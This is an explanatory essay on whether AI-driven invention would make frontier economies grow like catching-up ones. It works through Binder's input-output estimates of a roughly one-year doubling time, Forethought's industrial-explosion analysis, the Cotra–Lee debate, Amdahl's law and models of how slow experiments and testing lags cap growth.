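# Does fast invention by AI erase the difference between catch-up and frontier growth?

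## What are catch-up and frontier growth, and what would fast invention change?

Catch-up growth comes from adopting technology that already works somewhere else, while frontier growth depends on technology nobody has yet put to use. Economists separate the two because they happen at very different speeds. From 1980 to 2010, output per person rose by about 9 percent a year in China, which was largely installing machines and methods that richer countries already had. It rose by a little under 2 percent a year in the United States, which had few richer countries to copy. Dividing 0.693 by the continuous growth rate gives the doubling time, the time output takes to double. Output per person doubled about every eight years in China and about every forty in the United States.

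Copying explains only part of the gap. China also moved huge numbers of people from farms to factories and invested an unusually large share of its income. The terms describe kinds of growth more than kinds of country. An American firm that buys a machine its competitors have used for ten years is catching up, and Chinese battery makers now work at the frontier.

Copying is quicker because others have already done much of the work. Suppose a country wants its first large cement plant. Engineers elsewhere have shown that the kiln works, and earlier owners have found out what cracks, clogs and wears out. The country can buy the kiln and grinding mills instead of inventing them. A known design is a product, process or material like this, which people already make at scale, with its faults found and its production method settled.

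Not all of that history is written down. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on people who know which setting fixes which problem on which machine. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who debates him there, replies that AI companies would already have trained their systems on that knowledge, since automating such work is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. Either way, copying is fast for someone with access to the know-how and much slower with only the blueprints.

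### The replication argument

The distinction matters for AI because of a forecast called an industrial explosion, which is rapid, compounding growth of physical output once AI-run machines can build more machines like themselves. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a version in which robots make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the whole collection of factories has reproduced, so no single robot needs to copy itself.

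Why would this be fast? Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives an answer that needs no new technology at all. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. The argument then runs in three steps:

1. Today a shortage of workers holds back physical production. A firm can order another factory but can't order the people to staff it. So Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment.
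2. An AI that can do all human cognitive work can also operate robots. Workers then become one more thing that factories make.
3. An economy that makes its own workers can put most of its output into building more of itself, with the production methods it already has.

According to the replication argument, an industrial explosion could be fast because it would mostly copy known designs. Binder and Forethought both estimate a doubling time of roughly a year with present technology. Binder knows this will sound wrong to economists, whose standard theory makes growth at the frontier depend on new ideas. He replies that the theory assumes workers can't be manufactured. Without that assumption, an economy already at the frontier can grow the way a catching-up country does, by copying what it already has instead of what other countries have.

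A sceptic can accept all three steps and still expect the boom to fade, because copying only gives more of what already exists, and that may stop being enough. Binder himself expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. He thinks solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could take over, but at today's production costs growth would then be slower. Copying also cannot produce a medicine that nobody has discovered or a material that nobody has made. So growth may be fast only while known designs are being copied, and then fall back towards the pace of invention.

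Binder doesn't expect this, and his reason goes beyond the replication argument. He writes that within a few doublings, AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones, and the technology they built would transform production more radically than the copying had. This claim about invention needs its own defence.

### The invention reply

The invention reply is the claim that AI would invent so fast that the need for new designs would no longer slow growth. Cotra makes one of the strongest versions of this claim in a passage that JS Denain and Anson Ho quote in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). She argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent far faster than people could, and that their inventions would include still more powerful successors. "A year or two into this process", she expects "truly sci-fi technologies", such as molecular nanotechnology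 (machinery that works at the scale of molecules) and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

If she's right, the sceptic's worry mostly goes away. A factory that needed a new kind of motor would wait only slightly longer than one that ordered a motor from a catalogue. Old and new designs would still differ, but the difference wouldn't show up in the growth figures.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a way to measure how much faster invention would be. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved physical technology over roughly the past twenty years, across fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry and robotics. She then supposes that AI can do all of their intellectual work in 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, those fields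 would make in each calendar year.

She describes three camps. Believers in a fast takeoff think AI would first improve itself for some months, with little effect on the physical world, and would then create in months, weeks or even days what would have taken people centuries. Believers in a slow takeoff think AI can't improve itself explosively until machines have also automated the chip factories and power plants it depends on, but they still expect an unrecognisable world within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff. They think automated research might speed up growth modestly, or might only keep the frontier economy growing at 2 percent a little longer.

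These camps are very far apart. Two centuries of progress in two years would be a hundred years of progress per year. Denain and Ho mention a tenfold acceleration of growth, which they liken to fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. That would already be unprecedented, and it is ten times slower than the pace in this example.

The reply sounds like a single claim about intelligence, but it needs four premises:

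1. AI produces good designs quickly.
2. Those designs become proven products quickly.
3. Proven products spread through the economy quickly.
4. Growth needs new designs in the first place.

Each of these can be false while the others are true. A toy example shows why that matters. Say that engineers need two years to design a new motor, four years to test it and set up production, and six years to get it into most of the machines that could use it. An AI that cuts the design work to an afternoon shortens the wait from twelve years to ten. To bring it down to one year, something has to speed up the testing and the spreading as well. (The figures are made up; how long these steps really take is an empirical matter, and it varies a lot between products.)

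Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that AI systems would improve very rapidly once they had automated AI research, but they question whether very capable AIs would then produce very advanced technology within a couple of years. That step assumes that a lack of skilled workers is the main obstacle. But a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, whoever the developer is, and hardly anyone has worked out how hard nanotechnology would be for a stated number of AIs with stated abilities. The only public attempt they can name is another work by Binder, on a minimal solar power system that robots could build. Confident forecasts of "a year or two" are therefore based on much more thought about the AIs than about the technologies they're supposed to build.

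Even if AI produced excellent designs, the premise about proven products could fail, and factories would go on using the old ones. Forethought thinks something like this might happen for a while in some fields, because progress there needs physical infrastructure for experiments, which might not exist until the industrial explosion is under way. According to the invention reply, invention would sustain growth once copying had run its course, but in these fields copying would have to come first in order to build the laboratories.

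In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. The industry isn't heavily regulated, its companies are keen to automate, and they could take over parts of their supply chain that moved too slowly. These are decent reasons to expect fast adoption in chips and data centres, but they don't apply to hospitals or housebuilding, and Cotra doesn't say that they do.

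Unlike the other premises, the premise that growth needs new designs could be false and growth could still be fast. In that case the objection fails without the invention reply. This is more or less Binder's position for the early doublings. Cotra also relies on copying. In a separate essay for Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that once AI research no longer benefits from human help, automating the production of chips and power would mainly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough robots and other machinery for it to operate. That forecast is about manufacturing and deployment, and doesn't depend on spacecraft or nanotechnology.

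Binder and Lee disagree about whether the robots themselves are a known design. Binder thinks the hardware is good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, people have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple hooks. Lee thinks present humanoid robots fall well short of the human body in touch and fine manipulation, and further short in energy use, durability and cost of repair. If he's right and other machines can't fill the gap, an industrial explosion needs an invention before its first doubling, so the replication argument depends partly on the invention reply from the outset. Binder's best answer is that robots needn't resemble people, because engineers can redesign the work around simpler machines. Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor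 hands could do most tasks, though perhaps only after the world's machines had been adapted for them, with bigger knobs for example.

### A design, a prototype and a product

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "invention", which people use for three quite different achievements. Consider a better battery for a phone.

A computed design describes something that should work, such as a recipe for a new battery material that is calculated to store 50% more energy. A working prototype is an object that has worked at least once, under careful handling. For example, a chemist makes a few battery cells by hand, and they hold the predicted charge. The next stage is a product that a factory can make reliably at scale. For the battery, this means making millions of nearly identical cells that survive years of charging in heat and cold, don't catch fire, and are cheap enough for a phone maker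 to buy. Someone also has to show the phone maker that the cells meet these requirements, through tests and records that engineers call qualification.

Only the last of these adds much to output, but news that AI has "invented" a battery could refer to any of them. Faster thinking helps most directly with the computed design.

The steps between them can be long. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for rocket motion to argue that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket got to space 41 years later. Denain and Ho use this example to show that careful calculation can reveal future technology well in advance. It does show that, but it also shows that the hardware can come decades after a sound calculation. The 41-year gap isn't evidence of a natural minimum, though, because for much of that time few people were working on large rockets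 and few governments were paying for them. An economy full of AI researchers and robots would not lack effort or money.

Lee's favourite example of the step from prototype to product is Starship's delivery robots. Six years before the interview, he went to see some at George Mason University, where the wheeled boxes carried people's lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects some mixture of engineering work on reliability and repair, the human labour needed for upkeep, and thin profit margins. He expects the same gap with humanoid robots, and guesses it will take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to a hundred million or more robots that are affordable and easy to repair.

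Starship is weaker evidence against the invention reply than it first appears. If thin margins and the cost of human upkeep held it back, an economy with very cheap robot labour might not have the same trouble. The difficulty of making robots reliable is harder to dismiss, since someone has to run them until they break to learn how they break. Cotra would like to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand today for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, and mass production may lower it, but otherwise the obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to build one.

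Cotra also thinks AI systems far more intelligent than people might skip the robots and go straight to a more efficient technology that borrows from biology, such as tiny machines that copy themselves. She and Lee disagree about how soon such systems could discover it. Even in her scenario, the AIs still need to direct humans and robots in laboratory research, which takes time.

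## How fast could output grow without new inventions, and how much would they add?

The replication argument depends on how quickly an economy can build more of what it already builds. The faster it can do this, the less its growth depends on new inventions. The most detailed estimate comes from Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which estimates how long America's factories, mines and power stations would take to duplicate themselves if workers cost almost nothing.

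### The von Neumann growth rate

Binder starts with input-output tables, which are official records of what each industry buys from every other. For example, one entry gives the dollars of steel that go into each dollar of cars. He uses the 2017 American tables to follow 398 industries, and adds data on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry needs and how fast they wear out.

Binder then replaces the workers, so each industry has to buy robots and computing instead of labour. He prices a robot body at $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and repays its cost in six weeks. For the computing, he relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the processing power that would match a human brain, which implies that one server could replace more than a hundred workers. Carlsmith's plausible range spans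 four orders of magnitude, so this figure is very rough. The uncertainty has a limited effect on growth because robots and computers make up a small part of all the capital an economy needs. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and the work took ten times as much computing, Binder's economy would double in about 18 months instead of 10 or 11.

Finally, he assumes that people consume nothing, so all output beyond what replaces the materials used in production goes into more factories, machines and robots. Economists call such an economy's fastest possible steady growth rate the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

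A hypothetical economy that produces only steel and machines shows how the calculation works. It has 1,000 machines, some in a steelworks and the rest in a workshop. Each steelworks machine makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. Each workshop machine makes 4 new machines a year, using 10 tonnes of steel for each. One machine in ten wears out every year.

If 800 machines are in the steelworks and 200 in the workshop, the steelworks makes 8,000 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the 800 machines the workshop builds. A hundred of those replace worn-out machines, leaving 700 to add to the stock of 1,000. The growth rate is 0.7 a year, so the stock doubles in almost exactly one year. No other split can sustain a faster rate. With more machines in the workshop, some would stand idle for lack of steel, and with fewer, some steel would go unused.

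Two equations give the same answer without any trial and error. Write g for the growth rate, and let "steel" and "machines" stand for a year's output of each:

- steel = 10 × machines
- machines = (g + 0.1) × (steel/10 + machines/4)

The last bracket is the number of machines in use, with steel/10 in the steelworks and machines/4 in the workshop. Machine output must cover growth in that stock plus the tenth of it that wears out. Substituting the first equation into the second gives machines = (g + 0.1) × 1.25 × machines, so g + 0.1 = 0.8 and g = 0.7.

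Kogelschatz writes the condition for steady growth with any number of industries as (I − A − γB)x = 0. The vector x lists the output of every industry, A holds the materials used up per unit of output, B holds the capital required per unit of output, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the growth rate. The equation means that output must equal the materials used up plus the new capital needed for growth. Binder adds a term for wear and extra industries for robots and computing, and solves for the growth rate by computer.

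### From ten months to two years

Binder's central estimate is that physical output would grow at a rate of 0.788 a year, doubling in about 10.6 months. He doesn't convert this rate into GDP growth, because prices would change too much for the conversion to mean anything.

The central figure is for plants running day and night, as in a wartime emergency, with stops for maintenance and cooling. At today's operating hours, the rate would be 0.56. The table starts from emergency hours and applies Binder's other corrections one at a time.

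| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.6 months |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Plus construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Plus consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Construction delays reduce growth because a half-built factory ties up steel and concrete that could have gone into something already working. In the two-product economy, a six-month delay before each new machine starts work would cut growth from 0.70 to about 0.52. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of building. That is a reasonable assumption, since Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Even an average delay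 of two years for buildings would lower the 0.79 rate only to 0.49.

Consumption makes a bigger difference and is much harder to predict. For the last row of the table, Binder uses a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against greater consumption later, but people might choose quite differently than the planner does.

Binder finds that poorer ores of copper, iron and other metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Replacing oil would slow growth more. He estimates that a fully electrified economy could grow at 0.45 a year on solar power with four hours of battery storage, or 0.50 on nuclear power, at costs projected for 2030. Four hours of storage won't last through a night, so the solar figure is probably optimistic.

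Those rates don't account for construction lags or consumption, and they're already well below the 0.70 in the table. The table therefore overstates how fast an economy that uses no fossil fuels could grow. If lags and consumption reduced the electrified rates in the same proportion, output would double about every three years or a little more. This is only a rough adjustment, since lags matter less when growth is slower. That would still be very fast for a country whose output per person now takes forty years to double.

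None of these rates applies on the first day, because today's economy produces too little machinery and construction. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output, compared with about 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction would have to rise from under 5 percent to almost 20 percent.

The two-product economy has the same problem if it starts with 960 machines in the steelworks, mostly making steel for cutlery, and only 40 in the workshop, and machines can't be switched between the two. Even if people gave up new cutlery at once and every new machine went to the workshop until it could use all the steel, the number of machines would take about 17 months to double instead of 12.

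Binder estimates that electricity generation would double about four years after AGI arrived, and again two years later. Overall production would also take several years to double the first time. During those years, investors would bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods might become more expensive before they became cheap.

### Another estimate of about a year

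In Forethought's analysis, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar figure by cruder methods. They estimate how long the world's robots and similar machines would take to double in number, given today's physical technology and abundant AI to control them.

One of Davidson and Hadshar's methods compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to about half the value of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and settle on roughly a year or less.

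Their other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would take five months. But the $100,000 only covers the use of existing factory space, and a rapidly growing robot population would need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. Including that expense raises the estimate to between one and two years. Savings on human engineers and managers then lower it to about a year.

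The agreement with Binder is limited support because the two estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the factory comparison, Binder thanks Davidson for comments, and both calculations use the same official statistics on capital. If those statistics leave out something that factories need, both estimates will be too fast. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and in its appendix they expect the first doubling to take longer in the real world, something like a few years.

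### Are new ideas beside the point?

With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because a worker busy with one lathe has little use for a second. In a common textbook model where capital earns a third of income, doubling the machines raises output by only 26 percent.

If the number of workers doubles too, so does output. This is why Binder thinks it is irrelevant that new ideas may be getting harder to find. Someone could believe that every field of science is nearly exhausted and still accept the 0.788 figure.

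This is correct on its own terms, but a great deal of research has to happen before the calculation applies. Binder assumes AGI and robots that AGI can control, and nobody makes either at scale. He writes that current systems aren't close to AGI and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also concedes that current humanoid robots may lack dexterity. Binder expects advanced AI to solve this easily, which is a small version of the invention reply.

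Still, an economy that can't take off without a good robot hand has to wait for that invention only once. After that, it can keep making copies. The sceptic originally worried that an economy would need a new invention for every doubling, which Binder's assumptions don't imply.

Automation might also be incomplete. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers could move over from the other nineteen, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. If people had to do one task in five, production could grow by only a little over two doublings before further growth required more people or another invention. Both estimates depend on people being able to retrain for the remaining tasks.

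### What is possible and what is likely

Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, and commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because a von Neumann growth rate is a ceiling for a given set of production methods. It doesn't measure how likely it is that anyone will build the AI, that governments will permit the factories, or that the owners will reinvest what the factories make.

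Binder partly agrees. He thinks economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He says they may be right, but that this is a claim about technology. He is much more doubtful that economic constraints could prevent fast growth once the technology exists.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) argues that part of the money for investment now comes from workers' savings, which fall when automation lowers wages. It defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI can pay for everything that further automation requires. Machines might be able to copy themselves physically before then.

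The two-product economy illustrates the difference. Suppose its owners sell 600 of the 800 new machines abroad each year and spend the money on holidays. Half of the remaining 200 replace worn-out machines, so the stock grows at 10 percent a year instead of 70, even though the steelworks and the workshop are as capable as before.

Edhan and Hellman's model doesn't predict this. Automation also shifts income towards the owners of machines and AI, and if they save enough of it, investment need not fall even when a step in automation lowers output. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested only half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. A government worried about its neighbour would therefore have a strong reason to reinvest.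 This argument depends on rivalry, so a world with one dominant country, or an effective treaty, might save much less.

### How much faster could familiar methods go?

Binder thinks existing technology would allow even faster growth than his one-year doubling time implies. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets the automated economy choose among methods that American industry uses now or has used since 1947. His central estimate then becomes a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, before allowing for consumption.

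Part of the gain comes from removing things that only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Binder trusts this change most, and it gives a rate of 0.88 with construction lags included. He also expects AI to run ordinary plants more like the best ones, and to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, because it will be a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all of its working life.

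The more surprising part of the gain comes from old methods. Binder imagines a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people and a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more machinery for each tonne. The modern mill is the better choice at human wages, but if cheap robots do the work, the older one is better because it has less machinery to copy for each tonne of steel.

He also finds that the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy, with labour treated as free, has fallen by more than half since 1947. Seventy years of invention made workers more productive by giving them more machinery, which made the whole system slower to reproduce. New designs therefore speed up an industrial explosion only if they save capital or time, and while labour was expensive, engineers had good reason to concentrate on saving labour.

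A doubling time of four to eight months needs little new science but a lot of new engineering, because some of the work goes beyond copying. Engineers would have to rework the 1947 mill for robots, find suppliers for parts that are no longer in production, and relearn how to run it. A lathe that costs a fifth less and lasts half as long is a new product whose faults nobody has found yet, even if every part of it is familiar. Binder is unsure how far engineers could go in making equipment cheaper and less durable.

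### What better energy technology would add

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder moves beyond methods that industry has already used and asks how fast an energy system could reproduce. He starts from energy payback time, the time a power system takes to generate the energy used to build it. If a solar farm's payback time is one year, it needs at least a year to supply the energy for a second farm. The growth rate of an economy that runs on solar farms therefore can't exceed one divided by their payback time in years.

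With current methods, and without the offices and other things that serve human workers, Binder gets a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year for the whole economy, or a doubling every seven months. This is higher than 0.88 mainly because it leaves out construction lags. If the same economy ran entirely on electricity from today's solar panels, the rate would be 0.48, or a doubling every 17 months. Solar power would then be the main obstacle to faster growth, because the power industry would need almost 1.6 years to pay for a copy of itself.

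Binder next designs a solar power system that could be built quickly. Ordinary panels last about 25 years, and most of their material protects them from the weather. His would be thin plastic films that last one year, similar to the sheets farmers lay over soil. Robots would unroll the films across the ground and staple them down. Iron-air batteries would supply power at night. They store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust.

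If this system had storage and sent its power 1,000 kilometres, it would repay the energy used to make it in about ten days. When Binder adds the energy needed to build the factories and the time that construction and processing take, the shortest possible doubling time for this design is 16 days. Across his four designs, which differ in storage and transmission distance, this minimum ranges from roughly 9 to 23 days.

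Nobody has built such a system. The panels depend on two stacked layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well even in very thin films. Manufacturers don't yet make these stacked cells at commercial scale. The batteries need a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours in tests, but a year of service is 8,760 hours. Binder calls the catalyst's durability the biggest open assumption in his battery design. He used Claude, an AI model, to help with the designs and estimate the size of the factories.

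The low durability helps in one respect. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, panels only have to last until they are replaced, so engineers would have much less to prove than they do for a panel with a 25-year guarantee. But rapid growth uses up materials quickly. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, which is between two and three doublings above the world's present power use. At 16 days per doubling, the economy would reach that level from present use in less than two months. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing cells without caesium, so this economy would soon need another design.

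A more basic limitation is that the 16-day bound covers only energy. The rest of the economy also has to reproduce, and Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips may be slower because their supply chains are longer and more complicated. He can say less about those, since physics gives no simple minimum for making a chip.

When he makes energy free in the current-methods model, the growth rate rises from 1.15 to only about 1.5. The doubling time falls from seven months to five and a half, and then machine tools and steel limit growth. So if someone perfected the solar power system and nothing else changed, the whole economy would still take months to double, even though its power supply could double in a little over two weeks. The invention would still be valuable, because it could spare an economy that has run short of oil the 17-month doubling time of today's solar panels.

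### How much invention does each speed need?

Once capable AI and robots exist, output could double every one to three years using known designs, with little need for fast invention. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings, which would take about seven years after the initial transition at 26 months each, or ten to eleven years at the slower electrified rate. Better technology would make those years shorter and more pleasant.

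A doubling time of four to eight months requires the reworked mills and short-lived machines, so it depends partly on how quickly they can be engineered and tested. If a redesign failed, factories could keep using the existing version and grow more slowly.

For output to double in weeks, almost every part of production would need new inventions. A new power system wouldn't be enough without new ways to make machine tools, robots and chips. Higher productivity wouldn't be enough either, because new capital takes time to start work. In Binder's simplest model of construction lags, the growth rate g satisfies g = a × e^(−gτ), where a is how much new capital each unit of capital makes in a year and τ is how long new capital waits before it starts work. With a at 0.8 and a wait of six months, growth is about 0.59 a year. If machines become ten times as productive but the wait stays the same, growth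 rises only to about 2.4 a year, which is a doubling every three and a half months. Doubling in weeks would also require building and starting up factories in far less than six months.

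## What do growth models predict if research is automated but experiments stay slow?

Suppose an engine company takes ten years to develop a new engine. It spends five years thinking, which here includes design, calculation and interpreting results, and five years building and running test engines. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, that part takes six months and the whole project takes five and a half years. If AI does it a million times faster, the project takes five years and about three minutes.

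Engineers call the rule behind this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used it in the 1960s to show how little some programs gain from running on many processors at once. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the time that stays the same, and p/s is what remains of the thinking.

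| Speed of thinking | Speed-up if thinking is half the time (p = 0.5) | Speed-up if thinking is nine-tenths (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 100 times faster | 1.98 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times faster | just under 2 | 9.9 |
| Instant | 2 | 10 |

If thinking takes up a share p of the time that projects take now, automating it can speed them up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p). That limit is low compared with the speedup that the invention reply requires. A hundred years of progress in each calendar year is at the modest end of what believers in a fast takeoff expect. Reaching that pace purely by finishing the same projects sooner would require thinking to take up at least 99 percent of current project time, which might be the case in pure mathematics but can't be in engine development.

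It is easy to overestimate p, because it measures elapsed time and not hours of work. If engineers draw up the next design while a long endurance test runs, their thinking doesn't lengthen the project, so faster thinking would save no time.

Amdahl's law can also understate the possible speedup, because it is based on the company running the same tests as before. If AI chose tests so well that half of them became unnecessary, the maximum speedup for the engine would rise from twofold to fourfold. The law also describes only a single project. An economy with ten times as many laboratories could finish ten times as many engines a year, even if each one still took five years.

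### When does unlimited thinking hit a ceiling?

Economists have a standard way to describe how far one input can stand in for another, the constant-elasticity production function. With thinking and experiments as the inputs, it is

I = (α × T^ρ + (1 − α) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

I is the amount of invention in a year, T is the amount of thinking and E is the number of experiments, each measured as a multiple of today's level. α is the share of today's research spending that goes to thinking. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers can replace experiments with thinking. If experiments become 1 percent more expensive relative to thinking, researchers raise their ratio of thinking to experiments by σ percent.

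When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. With σ at exactly 1 and α at one half, a hundred times as much thinking gives ten times as much invention, and still more thinking gives still more invention. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so T^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking grows. Only the experiments are left in the formula, and invention can't exceed

E × (1/(1 − α))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With experiments at today's level, the ceiling on invention, as a multiple of what we have now, is:

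| Elasticity σ | Thinking is half of research cost | Thinking is nine-tenths of research cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | none | none |

The row for 0.5 repeats the limits from Amdahl's law because at σ = 0.5 the function reduces to Amdahl's formula, with α in place of p. The engine company, with its fixed list of steps, is therefore one case among many. If researchers can avoid some experiments by thinking harder, σ is higher and the ceiling rises steeply. In the right-hand column, the ceiling is 10 if σ is 0.5 and 1,000 if σ is 0.75, a range that covers most of the disagreement about AI and invention.

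The ceiling is also proportional to E, so it need not be permanent. If an industrial explosion doubled the number of laboratories every year by copying known designs, the ceiling would double every year too. But E doesn't reflect how long each experiment takes. With ten thousand furnaces, researchers could run ten thousand year-long tests at once, but they would still have to wait a year for the first result.

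### A delay inside the loop

How much does that wait matter if inventions build on each other? The following model is an illustration with invented numbers.

Let A be the number of designs that people or AIs have come up with so far. Each needs L years of testing, and nobody builds on a design until its testing is finished. What inventors can use today is therefore the stock of designs that existed L years ago. If they produce a new designs per year for each usable one, then A grows by a × A(t − L) per year. Under steady growth at a rate g, the stock L years ago was e^(−gL) times today's stock, which gives

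g = a × e^(−gL)

Binder's equation for construction lags has the same form, with a wait for factories instead of a wait for test results.

With a = 1 and a ten-year wait, the growth rate g is about 0.17 per year, a doubling every four years. If AI makes inventors ten times as productive, growth only doubles, to about 0.34, whereas it would rise tenfold if there were no wait.

| Productivity of inventors (a) | Growth with no wait | With a one-year wait | With a ten-year wait |
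|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.39 | 0.52 |

When designs multiply faster, a smaller share of them is old enough to have passed testing. At a growth rate of 0.34 and a ten-year wait for testing, inventors can build on only about 3 percent of existing designs. Cutting the wait from ten years to one raises growth from 0.17 to 0.57, while making inventors a hundred times more productive would raise it by less.

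These are long-run rates, and the first years would look different. When inventors suddenly become ten times as productive, they have a decade's worth of proven designs that they haven't fully exploited. In the first ten years the number of designs would grow about 48-fold, compared with a little under sixfold otherwise. But none of the extra designs would finish testing in that time, so there would be no more proven products than without the speedup.

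The illustration exaggerates the problem by starting from growth of 17 percent a year, far above anything at the frontier. If a is set so that growth starts at 2 percent a year with the same ten-year wait, a tenfold gain in productivity raises growth to about 9.5 percent, and a hundredfold gain raises it to about 23 percent. When growth is slow, a ten-year wait reduces it very little, because most current designs already existed ten years earlier.

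The assumption that every inventor has to wait matters even more. If a tenth of inventive work can instead build on untested designs straight away, then with a at 10 and a ten-year wait, growth is about 1.0 rather than 0.34, because the fast tenth can compound without the rest. Software might be like this, since a programmer can check a piece of code in minutes. This assumption is generous, though, because it treats inventions in the fast fields as perfect substitutes for those in the slow ones, and a robot with excellent software still needs a durable motor.

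### A delay outside the loop

A wait does much less harm if it comes after the loop, because it then postpones the gains without slowing their long-run growth. Suppose inventors can build on new designs at once, but factories must wait ten years for safety tests before using them. Invention then grows at the full rate a, and the products follow the same curve ten years later.

When growth is fast, a delay can still leave factories far behind. If the number of designs grows continuously at 100% a year, factories that are ten years behind have only one design for every 22,000 that exist. A forecast of new technology within "a year or two" is also wrong for any product that must wait ten years, at whatever stage the wait occurs.

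The same test can be outside the loop for some research and inside it for other research. During a trial of a new medicine, chemists can already use what they learned while making the molecule, so for them the trial is outside the loop. But the trial may also provide the first evidence of whether blocking a certain protein helps patients. Anyone who wants to design a second medicine around that protein has to wait for the result or gamble on it.

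### Weak links in the American economy

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built one of the most detailed models of how slow steps hold back automated growth. The slow steps in their model are tasks that people still do, so the delay comes mostly from waiting for human labour.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as many necessary tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. The tasks combine through a constant-elasticity function like the one above, with σ at 0.3. This makes each task a weak link, a step that limits the whole process if it stays slow, however fast the other steps become. Firms automate a task when machines can do it more cheaply than people, and the same machines help produce new ideas.

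Jones and Tonetti first apply this to American data from 1950 to 2023. Official statistics cover output, labour and capital, but nobody records what fraction of tasks machines perform. They therefore had ChatGPT list tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business as a whole rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

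They infer from these numbers that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation raises productivity mainly by moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth since then would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as fast. The tasks still done by people would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

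Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. In a January 2026 draft, they jokingly called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. If the true pace was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on the gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

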